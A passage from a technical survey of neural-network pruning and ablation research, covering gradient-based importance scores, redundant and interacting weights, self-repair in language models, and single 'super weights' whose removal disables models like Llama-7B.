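The first-order term alone did almost as well as both terms together. Optimal Brain Damage did worse in two of the networks, probably because it leaves out the gradient, which is no longer zero once the first weights have been removed. Using more steps also helped greatly, because each step then changed the network less and stayed within the range where the approximation was reasonable.

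*FAIR-Pruner* (2025) also found little reason to prefer second-order scores for moderate pruning. After three epochs of fine-tuning, networks pruned with first- and second-order scores finished within 0.04 percentage points of each other. The second-order score sometimes did better when pruning was more aggressive.

Such comparisons show whether a score picks out a harmless group of weights, which is easier than predicting the effect of each one. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) tested predictions more directly. It removed whole blocks of weights from a network that predicts the energies of arrangements of atoms, then compared the measured energy changes with the sum of the first-order estimates. The estimates became less accurate as it removed more blocks but stayed strongly correlated with the measured changes. Recalculating the scores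 at every step made the estimates more accurate but hardly reduced the damage from removal.

The worst result for Optimal Brain Damage is in *Marvelous Minified Models* (Harang and Sanders, 2023), where deleting the weights with the lowest scores consistently did more harm than deleting random ones. Harang and Sanders pruned a network that detects malicious software. In each round, they removed 10% of the weights from each of five layers, then fine-tuned the network.

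About a third of the scores were negative, which would be impossible at a true minimum. Weights that hardly mattered tended to score near zero, while the most negative scores belonged to weights with strong effects, so starting from the lowest score deleted some of the most influential weights first. Ranking by absolute value, as Evci did, would avoid this mistake. Harang and Sanders instead ranked the weights by how much their scores varied between examples, which worked best of all their methods for heavy pruning.

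They also tried a common shortcut that replaces the second derivative with a multiple of the squared first derivative. The shortcut had "very little correlation" with the exact second derivative, yet it was much better at choosing which weights to prune. This correlation is between two ways of calculating h, so it does not show that either score is uncorrelated with the effect of actually removing weights. The shortcut may work better simply because a square is never negative.

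A first-order estimate always predicts no change in KL divergence from the original model, because the divergence starts at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is zero. Laurent and colleagues note that the leading term for removing a weight w is ½F·w², where F is the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix, an average of squared first derivatives.

### Scores in language models

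Rounding all the weights of Llama 3.2 1B to four bits at once, as described earlier, raised the loss more than a hundred times as much as the first-order estimate predicted. Recent studies have used the same kind of estimate to select very small groups of weights.

Datta and colleagues set to zero the weights with the highest or lowest values of −w·g in three language models. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, reduced accuracy to nearly zero on most of their tests. After losing 8,000 weights, Qwen3-4B answered a word problem about a boy named Greg by repeating "Greg". It still solved the problem when Datta and colleagues removed the same number of weights chosen by size alone or by gradient alone.

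The score was therefore good at finding weights that matter, but its sign was unreliable. The first-order estimate predicts that removing the weights with the lowest (most negative) values of −w·g lowers the loss, but removing them also ruined the models. A straight-line estimate can easily get the direction of the change in loss wrong when a weight moves all the way to zero, and the 1,500 removals may also have interacted. Removing some of the weights one at a time would distinguish these explanations.

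Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used the score more selectively. They wanted to find weights that make Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B give in when a user suggests a wrong answer. They worked in four steps:

1. Collect 512 examples in which the model gives in, and average −w·g over them for every eligible weight. A high value predicts that removing the weight makes giving in less likely.
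2. Average |w·g| over ordinary questions and instructions, and rule out the weights with the highest values in each matrix.
3. Rank the remaining weights by the first score, and set the top 1,000 to zero.
4. Run the altered model, and measure how its answers change.

The altered models gave in less often, including on questions from a dataset not used in the selection. Their reading, factual recall and coding stayed close to their original levels. They also accepted correct information from reliable sources less often, which suggests that the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights. As a control, Shapira and colleagues removed random weights of similar size from the same matrices, which left general performance largely unchanged.

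A first-order score probably works better for this task than for the overall training loss, because training brings the average gradient on ordinary text close to zero, but not necessarily the gradient on a particular set of wrong answers. Shapira and colleagues still warn that adding up the separate scores ignores interactions between weights. A thousand weights form about 500,000 pairs, and two weights with small scores can have a large effect together. The selection also depended somewhat on the examples. When they drew new examples, 70% to 85% of the selected weights stayed the same.

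Neither study compares the score with the measured effect weight by weight, so it is unclear how accurate the scores are for single weights in a language model. This could be checked on a sample, since Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim have already measured the effects of removing thousands of single weights from small language models. The changes in cross-entropy ranged from more than 10⁻³ down to less than 10⁻⁶, where rounding errors hide the effect. Computing −w·g for the same weights would show how well it predicts the larger changes. For the smallest changes, the estimate may be more precise than the measurement, because it doesn't require subtracting two nearly equal losses.

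### Making a shortlist

These scores are best used to choose which weights to actually remove. For the model with 8 billion weights, computing the first-order scores takes a few seconds on the ideal processor described above, and removing the 1,000 highest-scoring weights one at a time takes under half an hour. The weights should be ranked by both average absolute score and average signed score, because each ranking finds weights that the other misses. The effects of removing weights chosen for their high scores should be measured on inputs that were not used to compute the scores.

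Testing the shortlist shows which of the selected weights have no effect, but it cannot reveal influential weights that the score missed. An experimenter can look for those by removing a random sample of weights from outside the shortlist, though this check has limited power in a large model. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen weights has a large effect, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of the unlisted weights do, which in a model with 8 billion weights could still be 24 million. Super weights are far rarer than that, and researchers usually locate them by looking for spikes in the activations.

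## Why removing one weight often changes nothing

If removing a weight doesn't change a model's answers, the weight may be unused on the test inputs, either because its source unit is inactive on all of them or because the unit it feeds stays off with or without it. Removing the weight may also change the logits, but not enough to change the answers. Or the weight may be redundant, because other weights can perform the same function.

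Removing an unused weight leaves the logits unchanged, and the recorded activations show why. Removing an outvoted weight does change the logits. Suppose two connections contribute +5 and −2 to a total, and the answer depends on the total's sign. Removing the negative connection moves the total from 3 to 5, but the accuracy stays the same. A virtual weight, which is a product of weight matrices linking two distant units, can be outvoted in the same way. Removing a redundant weight can leave both the answers and the logits unchanged, even if the weight carries a strong signal.

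In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) found a weight whose effect was outweighed by those of other weights, in a network small enough to test every connection. The network, built by an evolutionary algorithm to play the arcade game Space Invaders, scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. One of its output units represented taking no action. An input unit excited this output unit through one connection, and a negative connection from the output unit to itself kept its activity down.

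Removing the exciting connection alone made no particular difference, because the self-connection was already suppressing its effect. Removing the self-connection alone did more damage than any other single removal, because the network then chose "no action" far too often. Removing both restored the score. The unit as a whole also looked unimportant, because deleting it along with all 11 of its connections, including the self-connection, did no harm.

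### A redundant pair

In the simplest redundant pair, each of two weights supplies everything the output needs:

y = min(1, β₁ + β₂)

Here β₁ and β₂ are the fractions of the two weights that are kept. Each weight contributes 1 at full strength. A ReLU network can compute this function as 1 − ReLU(1 − β₁ − β₂).

| β₁ | β₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
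| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either weight alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. When both weights are scaled by the same factor β, the output stays at 1 until β drops to 0.5, then falls in a straight line. Each weight's response curve is flat while the other weight is intact. Once β₁ is 0, however, y equals β₂, so weakening the second weight at all lowers the output.

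Both weights are always active in this example, whereas in the earlier backup example the second path contributed nothing until the first lost strength. Full removal can't distinguish the two arrangements, because in both of them the output is 1 with either weight missing and 0 with both missing. Halving both weights does distinguish them, because the output would still be 1 here but 0.75 in the backup example.

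### Interactions and shared credit

The interaction between two weights is the effect of removing both, minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. For the redundant pair, it is −1 − (0 + 0) = −1. When a higher output is better, a negative interaction means that removing both weights does more damage than the two single removals added together. When the output is a loss, a positive interaction means this instead. In the game-playing network, removing both connections did less damage than removing the self-connection alone, so the interaction was in the opposite direction.

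In the second-order Taylor expansion, the interaction between weights 1 and 2 is h₁₂w₁w₂. For the two nearly duplicate inputs in the last section, this is 0.9, which equals the joint rise in loss of 1.9 minus the two single rises of 0.5 each. For the redundant pair, all the derivatives are zero at full strength, so the Taylor estimate is zero and misses the interaction completely.

Testing pairs can also miss an effect. If three weights feed the output and y = min(1, β₁ + β₂ + β₃), removing any one or two of them has no effect, so all the pairwise interactions are zero. Removing all three changes y by −1, and this is entirely a three-way interaction. Gong and colleagues use the general rule that the joint effect of a set is the sum of the interactions within all of its subsets.

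Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the joint effect among the individual weights. A weight's Shapley value is the damage added by its removal when the weights are removed one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. In the redundant pair, all of the damage occurs when the second weight is removed. Each weight is second in half of the orders, so each is assigned half of the damage. With three interchangeable weights, each is assigned a third.

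For n weights, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other weights, and f(S) is the score when only the weights in S are present. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, apply this formula to units. They chose it because no other rule has all of the following properties:

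- A unit that never affects the score gets zero.
- Interchangeable units get equal values.
- The values add up to the effect of removing everything.
- If the score is a weighted sum of two other scores, so are the values.

Their example is a network that returns the larger of two inputs between 0 and 10:

y = ½ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ½ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 0·D

D is a fourth hidden unit, whose outgoing weight is zero. Each hidden unit has only one outgoing weight, so removing the unit has the same effect as removing that weight. The values below assume squared error as the loss and uniformly distributed inputs.

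| Unit | Rise in loss when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| ½ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 2.1 | 6.25 |
| ½ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 2.1 | 6.25 |
| ½ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 29.2 | 37.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 33.3 | 50 |

Removing all four units raises the loss by 50, and the single removals together account for only two-thirds of that increase. Gradient scores account for none of it, because the original network makes no errors and every unit's score is therefore zero. The units' effects on the loss interact because squared error grows faster than the error itself. Their contributions to the output simply add up, and none of the units can replace another, so an interaction in the loss does not prove redundancy.

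Shapley values also can't show whether a weight is replaceable. If the output were 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂, each weight would again get 0.5, although removing either one would now halve the output. The interaction is −1 for the redundant pair and 0 for this one, so it distinguishes the two cases.

An exact calculation needs a run for every subset, which Ancona and colleagues consider infeasible beyond 15 to 20 units. They instead average over a few random orders. With five samples, scoring all the units in one layer of an image classifier on 100 images took 4 to 22 seconds. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders for their much smaller network. The exciting connection, which had seemed harmless to keep or remove, got a large negative value because it hurt performance in the many cases where the self-connection had already been removed.

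### Choosing what to remove together

Testing every pair of weights in a large network would take too long. A feedforward layer with two million weights has about two trillion pairs. At 1.6 seconds per run, the time estimated earlier for a model with 8 billion weights, testing them all would take about 100,000 years. Testing all the pairs in the model would take more than a trillion years, and testing groups of three would require additional runs.

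Researchers therefore have to guess which weights belong together. They can remove all the incoming weights of one unit, or remove a group of units with similar weights, since near-copies are the most likely to replace each other. They can also remove a component known to matter and see which others become important.

Gong and colleagues removed attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, from GPT-2 small. The task was again to name the recipient of a gift. Three heads normally help to produce the correct name, but removing all three reduced its original logit lead of 2.57 over the wrong name by only 0.28. Removing them along with eight backup heads identified in earlier work did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

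To find such backups automatically, they measured the effect of removing each remaining head, both in the original model and with the three main heads already removed. They then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. When a known backup was paired with another head at random, this method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 60% when heads were ranked by single removals in the original model. When they started by removing three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the method ranked the backup higher only 40% of the time, so it depends on removing the right heads first.

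The method needs 284 runs: two for each of the 141 remaining heads and two for reference. Testing every pair among all 144 heads would take 10,296 runs. A version of the method that used gradients instead of removals did almost as well, at 93.8%.

The gradient version could be used to search for a single weight's partners with little compute. An experimenter could compute the slope in β for every weight, remove the weight under study, compute all the slopes again, and look for the largest increases. In the earlier backup example, the second weight's slope rises from 0 to 1 once the first weight is gone. The search would still miss a partner that is stronger than it needs to be, because its response curve stays flat near β = 1 even after the removal. Gong and colleagues tested only heads, so we don't yet know how well this works for individual weights.

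### Damage to units and scattered weights

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed units from a small digit classifier, alone and in pairs, by zeroing all 784 of each unit's incoming weights. Removing one of the 20 units in the first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. Four units had similarly small effects. The distribution of their incoming weights had hardly changed since random initialization, so they were probably unused rather than redundant.

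Removing some pairs of units did more damage than the two single removals combined. With units 12 and 19 both removed, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s that it still classified correctly when either unit was removed alone. Meyes and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, but accuracy can't establish that. Suppose the correct digit leads by 3, and two unrelated units each contribute 2 to that lead. Removing one leaves a lead of 1, so the network still answers correctly, while removing both leaves −1. Yet the contributions add exactly, and neither unit compensates for the loss of the other. Measuring the interaction in the logits would have shown which explanation was right.

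They also retrained a large image classifier after removing a quarter of the filters from one of its two most sensitive layers. After one pass through the training data, accuracy was within a percentage point of the original. But retraining, like the adjustment in Optimal Brain Surgeon, changes the surviving weights, so the recovery does not show that the network already had spare weights.

Experiments that remove scattered weights come closer to testing the effect of a single weight. Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed random weights from one layer at a time in AlexNet, an image classifier. The original network had the correct label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images. Removing half of the weights in the first convolutional layer reduced this to 26.9%. Removing half in the second layer reduced it to 60.7%, and removing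 half in any one of the next three layers left it at 70.8% or higher.

Most single weights in those later layers must therefore have little effect on accuracy when removed alone. The shape of the decline also suggests a safety margin, because accuracy in the later layers fell slowly at first and then steeply, much as in the redundant pair when both weights shrink together. In the first layer, accuracy fell almost in a straight line from the start.

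In all but one comparison, removing whole units did more damage than removing the same share of scattered weights. This makes sense if the weights into a unit overlap more in function than the units themselves do. A unit that has lost half its inputs may still produce a weaker or noisier version of its signal, while a deleted unit produces nothing. AlexNet's fully connected layers were even more robust, and two of them could lose 80% of their weights with a drop of less than 5%. But AlexNet was trained with dropout, which switches off random units in those layers during training, so that result may not apply to networks trained without it.

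### Removing a shared direction

If many units carry the same signal, an experimenter can remove the signal instead of any particular unit. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) tried both kinds of removal in a 125-million-parameter language model. Part of each feedforward layer computed explicit logical combinations, such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separated function words like "the" from content words. Removing its output changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats.

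Oskin then removed the direction that distinguishes function words from content words from the layer's entire output. A direction here is a fixed pattern across the numbers in the residual stream, and many units can contribute to it. Removing this direction raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size. For a unit that tracked sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. So the model used these signals, even though removing the single unit had a negligible effect. The ratios do not measure the absolute damage, which could still be small if removing a random direction does very little.

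The same pattern appeared across layers. Removing the logical units from all layers at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from the separate removals added up to about 3.5 nats. Removing the same number of ordinary units raised it by 4.63 nats, so most of this damage was not specific to the logical units.

Removing a direction also changes weights. If W is the matrix that writes to the residual stream and u is a unit vector in that direction, W is replaced with (I − uuᵀ)W. This edit usually changes nearly every entry of W slightly, so it can show that the model uses a signal without showing which weights are replaceable.

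### Later layers can offset the damage

A removal can also have little effect because later layers respond to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They then compared the direct effect on the logit of the model's top token, which counts only the loss of the layer's own contribution, with the total effect, which also includes the resulting changes in later layers.

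For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers lose an input they had relied on. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often raised the token's logit more than before, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Some late feedforward layers, which normally lower the logit of the top token, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, although other researchers had suspected that dropout causes networks to learn to compensate like this.

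A later layer that always cancels a fixed share of an earlier layer's effect would be enough to produce the 70% recovery. Suppose one layer adds x to a logit, and a later layer always adds −0.7x. If x is 10, the two together add 3. Removing the first layer removes both its 10 and the −7 that depended on it, so the logit falls by only 3. The later layer appears to have repaired most of the damage, but it does the same calculation before and after the removal.

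*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair generally works this way. It tests four language models on whether statements are true. In each model, one or two units carry about half of the signal that determines the answer. The experiment varies this signal from full strength (λ = 1) through zero to complete reversal (λ = −1), and measures how much each of 81 downstream units or directions contributes to the correct answer. A backup that switches on only when the signal is lost should give a flat line followed by a rise. For 68 of the 81, the contribution instead fitted a sloping straight line:

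contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ was negative for 52 of them, so they worked against the signal in the original model. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others, with a typical error of 9% of the range. The accuracy of these predictions is good evidence against a single shared threshold, but weaker evidence about individual prompts, because averaging over many prompts with different thresholds can also produce a nearly straight line.

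The formula offers another explanation for backups that look dormant. If own is 2 and γ is −2, the unit contributes 0 in the original model and 2 once the signal is gone. Removing the unit from the original model would have no effect, but only because two influences on it cancel. Gong and colleagues showed that their backup heads do compensate. Holding these heads at their original outputs after the main heads were removed sharply reduced the correct name's lead. This result is consistent with either a steady offset or a switch. On the same task, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found that seven of the ten heads it could test followed a straight line, all with negative slopes.

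Offsetting occurs in undamaged models too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven language model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. If both contributions have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The correction also grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output, so weakening that output would weaken the correction. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

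All of these experiments disturbed whole layers, heads or units. Removing a single weight typically causes a much smaller change, which may be too small to trigger a backup that responds only above a threshold. A proportional offset would still cancel the same percentage of a small change as of a large one, so it is probably the more common obstacle in single-weight experiments.

### Why patching can give a different answer

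Activation patching can make a component look decisive even if removing it changes nothing. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais shows that this can happen without any repair by later layers. Suppose a component adds c(A) to a score on input A and c(B) on input B. The changes to the score on B are then

patching from A into B: c(A) − c(B)

removing the component: −c(B)

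Patching measures how the component's contribution differs between two inputs, while removal measures the contribution itself on one of them. A single weight w contributes w times the source unit's activation, so the same formulas apply if the patch affects only that connection.

Suppose two components each contribute +2 on input A and −1 on input B, and the sign of the total decides the answer.

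| Intervention | Total on A | Total on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | −2 |
| Remove one component | +2 | −1 |
| Patch one component from A into B | +4 | +1 |

Patching either component flips the answer on B, because the component's contribution there changes from −1 to +2. Removing just one of them doesn't flip either answer, because the other component still has the right sign on both inputs. Conversely, if a component contributes +3 on both inputs, patching it has no effect, but removing it lowers both totals by 3.

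Khemais also compared patching with weight editing in a small transformer that looks up symbols in a list of pairs. Some questions show the symbol itself, and others show a coded version that the network has to decode first. Patching the output of one feedforward layer between the two kinds of question flipped the answer 85% of the time. Khemais then edited the layer's output weights to remove the main directions in which the two kinds of question differed. The network still answered 57% of the coded questions correctly. Nearly all of its errors were the answers it would have given if it had skipped decoding, so the edit did impair decoding as intended. Either other parts of the network could also decode the symbol, or the edit left some of this layer's decoding intact.

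## Single weights whose removal disables a language model

Redundancy protects most of the weights in a language model, but not all. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the roughly seven billion weights in Llama-7B to zero, and the model produced gibberish. They call such a weight a super weight. As a control, they kept the super weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than it.

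| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.11% | 5.67 | 0 |
| Super weight removed | 35.14% | 1,211 | 5.36 |
| 7,000 other weights removed | 69.22% | 6.08 | 0.07 |

Removing the one weight raised the loss 77 times as much as removing the other 7,000. Random guessing would score about 30% on average, so the model had little ability left. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

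### From one weight to one huge activation

The super weight belongs to an early feedforward layer. In Llama models, each hidden unit in such a layer multiplies two weighted sums of the layer's input h, after passing one of them through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A final matrix, the down-projection, turns the hidden activations into the layer's output:

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·h) × (uᵢ·h)

outputⱼ = Σ wⱼᵢaᵢ

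Each outputⱼ goes into one channel of the residual stream, meaning one of the numbers the stream holds at each position. Llama-7B's super weight links hidden unit 7003 to channel 3968 in layer 2. At one position, usually the first token, unit 7003 has a large activation, which the super weight amplifies so much that their product dominates the sum. Because later layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, the huge value stays in channel 3968 at the same position and size, whatever the prompt. Researchers already knew of such values, called massive activations. Yu and colleagues traced them to single weights and found that removing the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75%.

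Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out why so few tokens trigger the effect. In Llama 2 7B, SiLU hardly changes its input on these tokens, and for the hidden units that matter, gᵢ and uᵢ point in nearly the same direction. The layer therefore roughly squares the input's projection onto a direction s:

outputⱼ ≈ λ(s·h)²

Normalisation fixes the length of h at √d, where d is the number of channels. The output is therefore about λ·d·cos²θ, where θ is the angle between h and s. An input with a cosine of 0.9 produces 81 times the output of one with a cosine of 0.1. The affected channels spike together because they share almost the same s. Near the end of the model, one or more layers cancel the massive activation by adding an equally large value with the opposite sign.

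Every layer in between normalises the residual stream before using it. When one entry is enormous, normalisation makes all the others tiny, so these layers receive almost the same input from that token in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe this nearly constant input as an implicit parameter of the model. Attention heads can use it as an attention sink when no other token is relevant.

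### How much of the damage the activation explains

To test whether the massive activation accounts for the damage, Yu and colleagues removed the super weight and then restored the massive activation in the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, recovering about 42% of the lost accuracy. They concluded that the massive activation explains only part of the super weight's influence.

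The true share of lost accuracy that the restoration recovered may be smaller. On two of the seven tests, the paper's table gives the restored model the same score as the original to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. On the other five, the restoration recovered 31% of the lost accuracy. It lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 from 1,211 to 721, which reversed only 10% of the rise in loss.

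The super weight affects the model only through the single channel it feeds, so restoring that channel at every position would completely undo the removal. If the restored value was accurate, the remaining damage must therefore come from other tokens. A text may also contain more than one massive activation. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) note in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that massive activations also appear at delimiters.

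Removing the super weight also shifts the model's predictions towards common function words and punctuation. Over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, while the probability of a full stop rose fivefold and that of a comma tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress these words. But a model that could no longer use the context would also predict common words, so the shift may be a symptom of the damage and not a separate function of the weight.

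### Finding super weights with a single prompt

Because a super weight produces such a large activation, Yu and colleagues can find it without gradients or test data:

1. Run the model on any prompt. For each layer, record the largest activation entering the down-projection and the largest one leaving it.
2. Find a layer where both spike.
3. Note which hidden unit has the input spike and which channel has the output spike. The weight between them is the candidate.
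4. Set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the largest activations have shrunk greatly.

Most of the models that Yu and colleagues searched had no more than three super weights. Phi-3-mini had the most, with six. Super weights in the same model often feed the same channel. All four in OLMo-7B feed channel 269, and all three in Llama-30B feed channel 5633. The six in Phi-3-mini connect two hidden units to the same three channels. One of the super weights they list is in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, although they write that super weights always occur in an early layer. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions did not change the positions of their super weights.

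They also found that AWQ, an existing compression method, had scaled up Llama-7B's super weight by a factor of 12. AWQ automatically searches for weights to protect from rounding errors.

### Strengthening and weakening

Yu and colleagues multiplied the super weights of four models by factors from 0 to 3. In each model, some factor above 1 improved average accuracy, by 0.39 percentage points in Llama-7B and by 0.04 to 0.10 in the other three. They chose the best factor using the same tests they used to measure the gain, so improvements this small could come from the selection alone.

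Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, give more detail about attenuation, but for small groups of units instead of single weights. They added noise to a model's input, ranked the units by how much their activations changed, and removed them in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In 21 models with up to 72 billion weights, this took 3 to 45 units, which they call critical neurons. Most were in down-projections. Removing one of these units removes thousands of weights at once.

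They then multiplied the activations of these units by β. The table shows the perplexity of two models with 70 billion weights.

| β | Llama-3.3-70B (7 units) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (3 units) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Both models work almost normally at half strength (β = 0.5) and collapse somewhere between β = 0.5 and β = 0.3. Between β = 1 and β = 0.8, the Llama model's loss falls by 0.004 nats. Extending that line to β = 0 predicts a fall of 0.02 nats, but the loss actually rises by 13.5 nats. This may be why ranking units by gradient failed to find these few units. Removing as many as 1,000 units chosen by that ranking did far less damage than removing these few.

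The last row is more surprising, because reversing the sign of the activations does much less harm than removing them. The models' performance seems to depend more on the size of the values in these units than on their sign. Normalisation could explain this, since a large negative entry shrinks the rest of the list just as much as a large positive one.

Critical neurons also differ from super weights in how their removal affects a model. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing any one of the four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9. Removing all four raised it to 1.6 million, so almost all of the damage comes from a four-way interaction. In Llama-7B, removing the one super weight was enough to disable the model.

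### A replication with mixed results

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the removal experiment on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. For five of the models, they removed weights at positions that Yu and colleagues had identified, and all five collapsed.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
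| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → too large to compute | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → too large to compute | 80.8% → 25.1% |

ARC-Easy is a set of four-option school science questions, so guessing scores about 25%. OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy despite its very high perplexity, because choosing among four answers is much easier than predicting text.

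Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights in the down-projections of the other five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B), and neither perplexity nor accuracy changed noticeably. They conclude that the damage "does not universally apply to all LLMs". But they chose these weights by size and did not search for activation spikes, so the result shows only that the largest weights in these models are dispensable.

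At least one of the five does have super weights. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, used the spike search on Llama-3.2-1B and found four, all on connections from the same hidden unit. Removing these weights made the model answer a simple equation with strings of meaningless syllables, whereas removing random weights left its answer unchanged. Removing only two weights might not have revealed a group like this, even if both belonged to it, given that Llama-3.2-1B still worked after any three of its four critical neurons were removed.

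The replication also tested whether the spikes depend on the input. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples, while the next most consistent position did so in only 63% of them. Yu and colleagues list two super weights for this model, so a weight can produce a reliable spike without being on their list.

### Training super weights alone

Subramanian and colleagues found that training only the few weights a model depends on heavily was a poor way to adapt it to a new task. They trained between 100 and 8,192 of the largest weights in the two OLMo models and froze all the others. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training the neighbouring matrix entries as well, up to 36,864 weights in total, did not help.

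Training 4,096 random positions in OLMo-1B's down-projections instead raised its accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%. A low-rank update, which changes every entry of these matrices in a coordinated pattern, raised it to 68.8%. So neither the choice of matrix nor the small number of trained weights caused the failure, although the random control used only one training run.

Subramanian and colleagues argue that changing these weights in isolation disrupts their relationship with the frozen weights around them. The size of the source activations probably matters too, because the optimiser they used moves each trained weight by a similar absolute amount, and the same movement changes the output far more when the weight's source unit has a very large activation. Their larger groups also consist mainly of large weights that are not super weights, so the results are better evidence about training large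 weights than about training super weights specifically.

### Repairing the damage by another route

An independent researcher has shown that OLMo-1B can recover from losing a super weight without having it restored. Setting one of the model's two super weights to zero raised perplexity on a sample of WikiText-2 from 17.4 to 2,884. The model then completed "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in" with "the ocean" and began repeating itself.

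The researcher then froze the damaged model and trained a correction to one row of the down-projection, the row that feeds the same channel as the missing weight. Training took 400 small steps on a laptop processor, with the original model's predictions as the target. Perplexity fell to 25.2, and the model placed Tokyo in Japan. Removing the weight had raised the loss by 5.11 nats. After the repair, the loss was 0.37 nats above its original value, a recovery of about 93%.

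The correction spread the repair over dozens of other entries in the row rather than simply restoring the missing weight. Keeping only the 16 largest entries made performance significantly worse. Other hidden units had taken over much of the missing weight's function.

The super weight is still necessary by the removal test. But such brief training of one row could hardly have taught the model English or geography from scratch, so the removal must have left that knowledge in the other weights while making it unusable. As in Optimal Brain Surgeon, adjusting other weights greatly reduced the damage from the removal, here to about a fourteenth. The repair acted entirely through the original channel, which suggests that the model depends more on a suitable signal in that channel than on the particular weight that supplies it.

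### Super experts

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each feedforward layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Su and colleagues call the experts that produce massive activations super experts. They found three among the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, in layers 1, 2 and 3.

Removing these three experts raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86. In the model's reasoning mode, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 88% to 1.4%. Removing three random experts had almost no effect. Three experts in the last layer also produced large spikes, but removing them raised perplexity only to 8.71, so a spike alone does not prove that the component producing it is important to the model's performance.

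Su and colleagues traced the effect to one weight in each of the three experts, all feeding channel 940. With only these three weights removed, the model could begin solving an equation but soon got stuck repeating "Wait, no, that's not." Su and colleagues give sample answers but no perplexity for this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the damage from removing the whole experts comes from these weights.

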